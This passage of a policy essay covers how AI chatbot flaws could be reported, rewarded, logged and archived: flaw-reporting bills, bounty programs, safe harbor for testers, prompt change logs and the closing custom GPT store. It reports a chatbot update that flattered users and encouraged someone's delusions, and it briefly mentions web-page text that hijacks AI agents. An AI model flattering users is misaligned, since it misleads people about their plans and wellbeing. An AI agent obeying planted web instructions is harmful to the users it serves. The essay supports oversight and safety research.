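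### Reports and rewards

Researchers can look up flaws in ordinary software in the National Vulnerability Database, which the US standards agency NIST runs, but no equivalent exists for chatbot behavior. In June 2026, three members of Congress introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, which would have NIST set up a voluntary reporting program. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0, an early step in the legislative process. According to the committee, the bill would also support common definitions and a national database of vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would also improve the tracking of AI safety and security incidents.

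It is unclear whether ordinary users could file reports under the House bill. The office of Rep. Deborah Ross, one of its sponsors, describes a program for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. If only developers can report, a user with a worrying transcript would first have to persuade the company to report it. California has had a channel open to the public since January 2026, but it only covers critical safety incidents, and flattery by a model would almost certainly not count as one.

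A standard form would also have to suit flaws that come and go. A software bug usually reappears whenever someone repeats the same steps in the same version, while a chatbot may flatter one user and not the next. To report the April update usefully, a user might have written that ChatGPT praised a bad business plan in 14 of 20 new chats on April 26, on the free plan with memory off, and attached the prompt. Staff could rerun that test in minutes. But most people won't do 20 runs or fill in a long form, so a developer that accepted only complete reports would lose many early warnings. It would make more sense to accept a screenshot and let volunteers or staff add the rest.

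Payment might persuade more people to do the work. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public program that pays for reports of AI safety and abuse problems, alongside its program for conventional security flaws. The new program covers, for example, text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. General ways around content rules don't qualify without demonstrable harm. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

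The Reddit post about the business plan would probably have earned nothing. A report of ChatGPT encouraging someone's delusions would have been stronger evidence of harm, but the remedy was to replace the whole model, which is hard to call a specific fix.

Strict rules are needed because if OpenAI paid for any strange answer, people would regenerate replies until they got one. The 50% requirement prevents this in reports of hijacked agents, but a similar rule for other flaws would exclude a dangerous reply that appears in one conversation in a thousand. For rare flaws, staff could run the submitted prompt a few thousand times and pay according to how often the flaw appears and how much harm it could do.

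### Protection for testers

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. They propose a safe harbor, in which companies promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow certain rules.

HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reward programs for other businesses, introduced a voluntary safe harbor for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to exempt researchers from some restrictive terms of service, and to support them if a third party makes a claim against them. The safe harbor covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls, so a researcher testing a custom assistant that sends data to an outside service would also need that service's permission. HackerOne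 names Anthropic as a customer but doesn't say in its announcement which companies have adopted the safe harbor.

The largest developers prefer to choose their testers or set their own conditions. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI selects outside testers through applications and decides what they work on, sometimes for only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic supports publication of security flaws but asks researchers to coordinate the timing with it. Coordination is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but for a finding that a model flatters users, it would delay a warning that users could act on immediately.

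US law gives researchers little protection. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers, but the policy gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, and it may not cover all AI research. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 review by the security group disclose.io, found that none of the ten bills, four of which were already law, had a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses an AI model. Draft guidance from NIST recommends a safe harbor for outside safety researchers, but companies can ignore it.

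Opponents of protecting testers can reasonably say that an attacker would claim to be a researcher too. Their requests may look identical, as NIST acknowledges for cybersecurity in its draft. Companies could protect only testers they have approved, but that favors universities over the hobbyists who find many of these behaviors. Judging testers by their conduct would be fairer. They could qualify by using their own accounts, leaving other people's data alone, stopping once they had shown the problem and reporting it promptly. For most studies in this field, a right to appeal a suspended account would matter more than protection from prosecution, because their methods, such as asking a chatbot for business advice 200 times, aren't crimes.

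### Dated change logs

The forum member who complained about flattery also asked when users would get a real account of how the model changes from day to day. Some logs exist. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list changes to its apps by date, and xAI's GitHub history records each edit to the prompts it publishes. OpenAI has kept release notes for ChatGPT throughout, but admitted that those for its GPT-4o updates contained too little information. It didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

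A developer can update its log regularly without revealing much about model behavior. In its September 1 entry, Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and its companion model as the world's most advanced for coding and knowledge work, and links to a blog post for more. Readers had to compare the prompts to learn that the company had dropped its instruction against encouraging users to rely on Claude.

Neumann and colleagues want companies to record what they changed in a prompt, when, why, who approved it, and what effects they expected. The expected effects would be especially useful to outsiders. If OpenAI had written in April that it expected slightly warmer answers, they could have seen from the first screenshots that the change had gone further than planned.

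Companies often give an update to some users before others, so users can't tell from a single date which version they had. Companies could solve this by showing a version number in each chat. Explaining every safety change might also help attackers, though a company could log the date immediately and the reason later. Few people want to read about every edit, but 55% of the survey participants who answered the question wanted information about the prompt when the system changed. A short notice linking to the full log would suit most of them.

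### Keeping a record of a closing store

Custom GPTs are due to disappear from most ChatGPT plans on December 11, and much of the evidence about them will disappear too. OpenAI has described how creators can move their own GPTs but doesn't appear to have announced any archive for researchers. The surviving evidence is mostly material that outsiders collected, including the public listings from the two large crawls of the store. Neumann and colleagues have released a dataset that includes 1,107 prompts for custom assistants. Those prompts came from a community collection on GitHub, so people chose which ones to save, and somebody would have to check their accuracy.

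Builders have the strongest objection to a fuller archive. They wrote their instructions expecting them to stay private, and the attached files may include customer records or copyrighted books. OpenAI could keep the public listings for everyone, ask builders for permission to preserve their instructions, and leave out files and conversations. Approved researchers could study the instructions under an agreement not to republish them.

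Cost is a weaker objection because few GPTs had a large audience. Based on Su's dataset, an archive of about 720 GPTs would include every one with more than 100,000 conversations. A random sample of a few thousand others could represent the rest.

Saved instructions won't preserve a GPT's behavior, since the same text can produce different answers on a newer model. Before the store closes, OpenAI could ask each GPT in the archive a fixed set of harmless questions several times and save the replies with the date and model version. Outsiders can do this for a few dozen popular GPTs, within ChatGPT's message limits and terms of service, until the links stop working.
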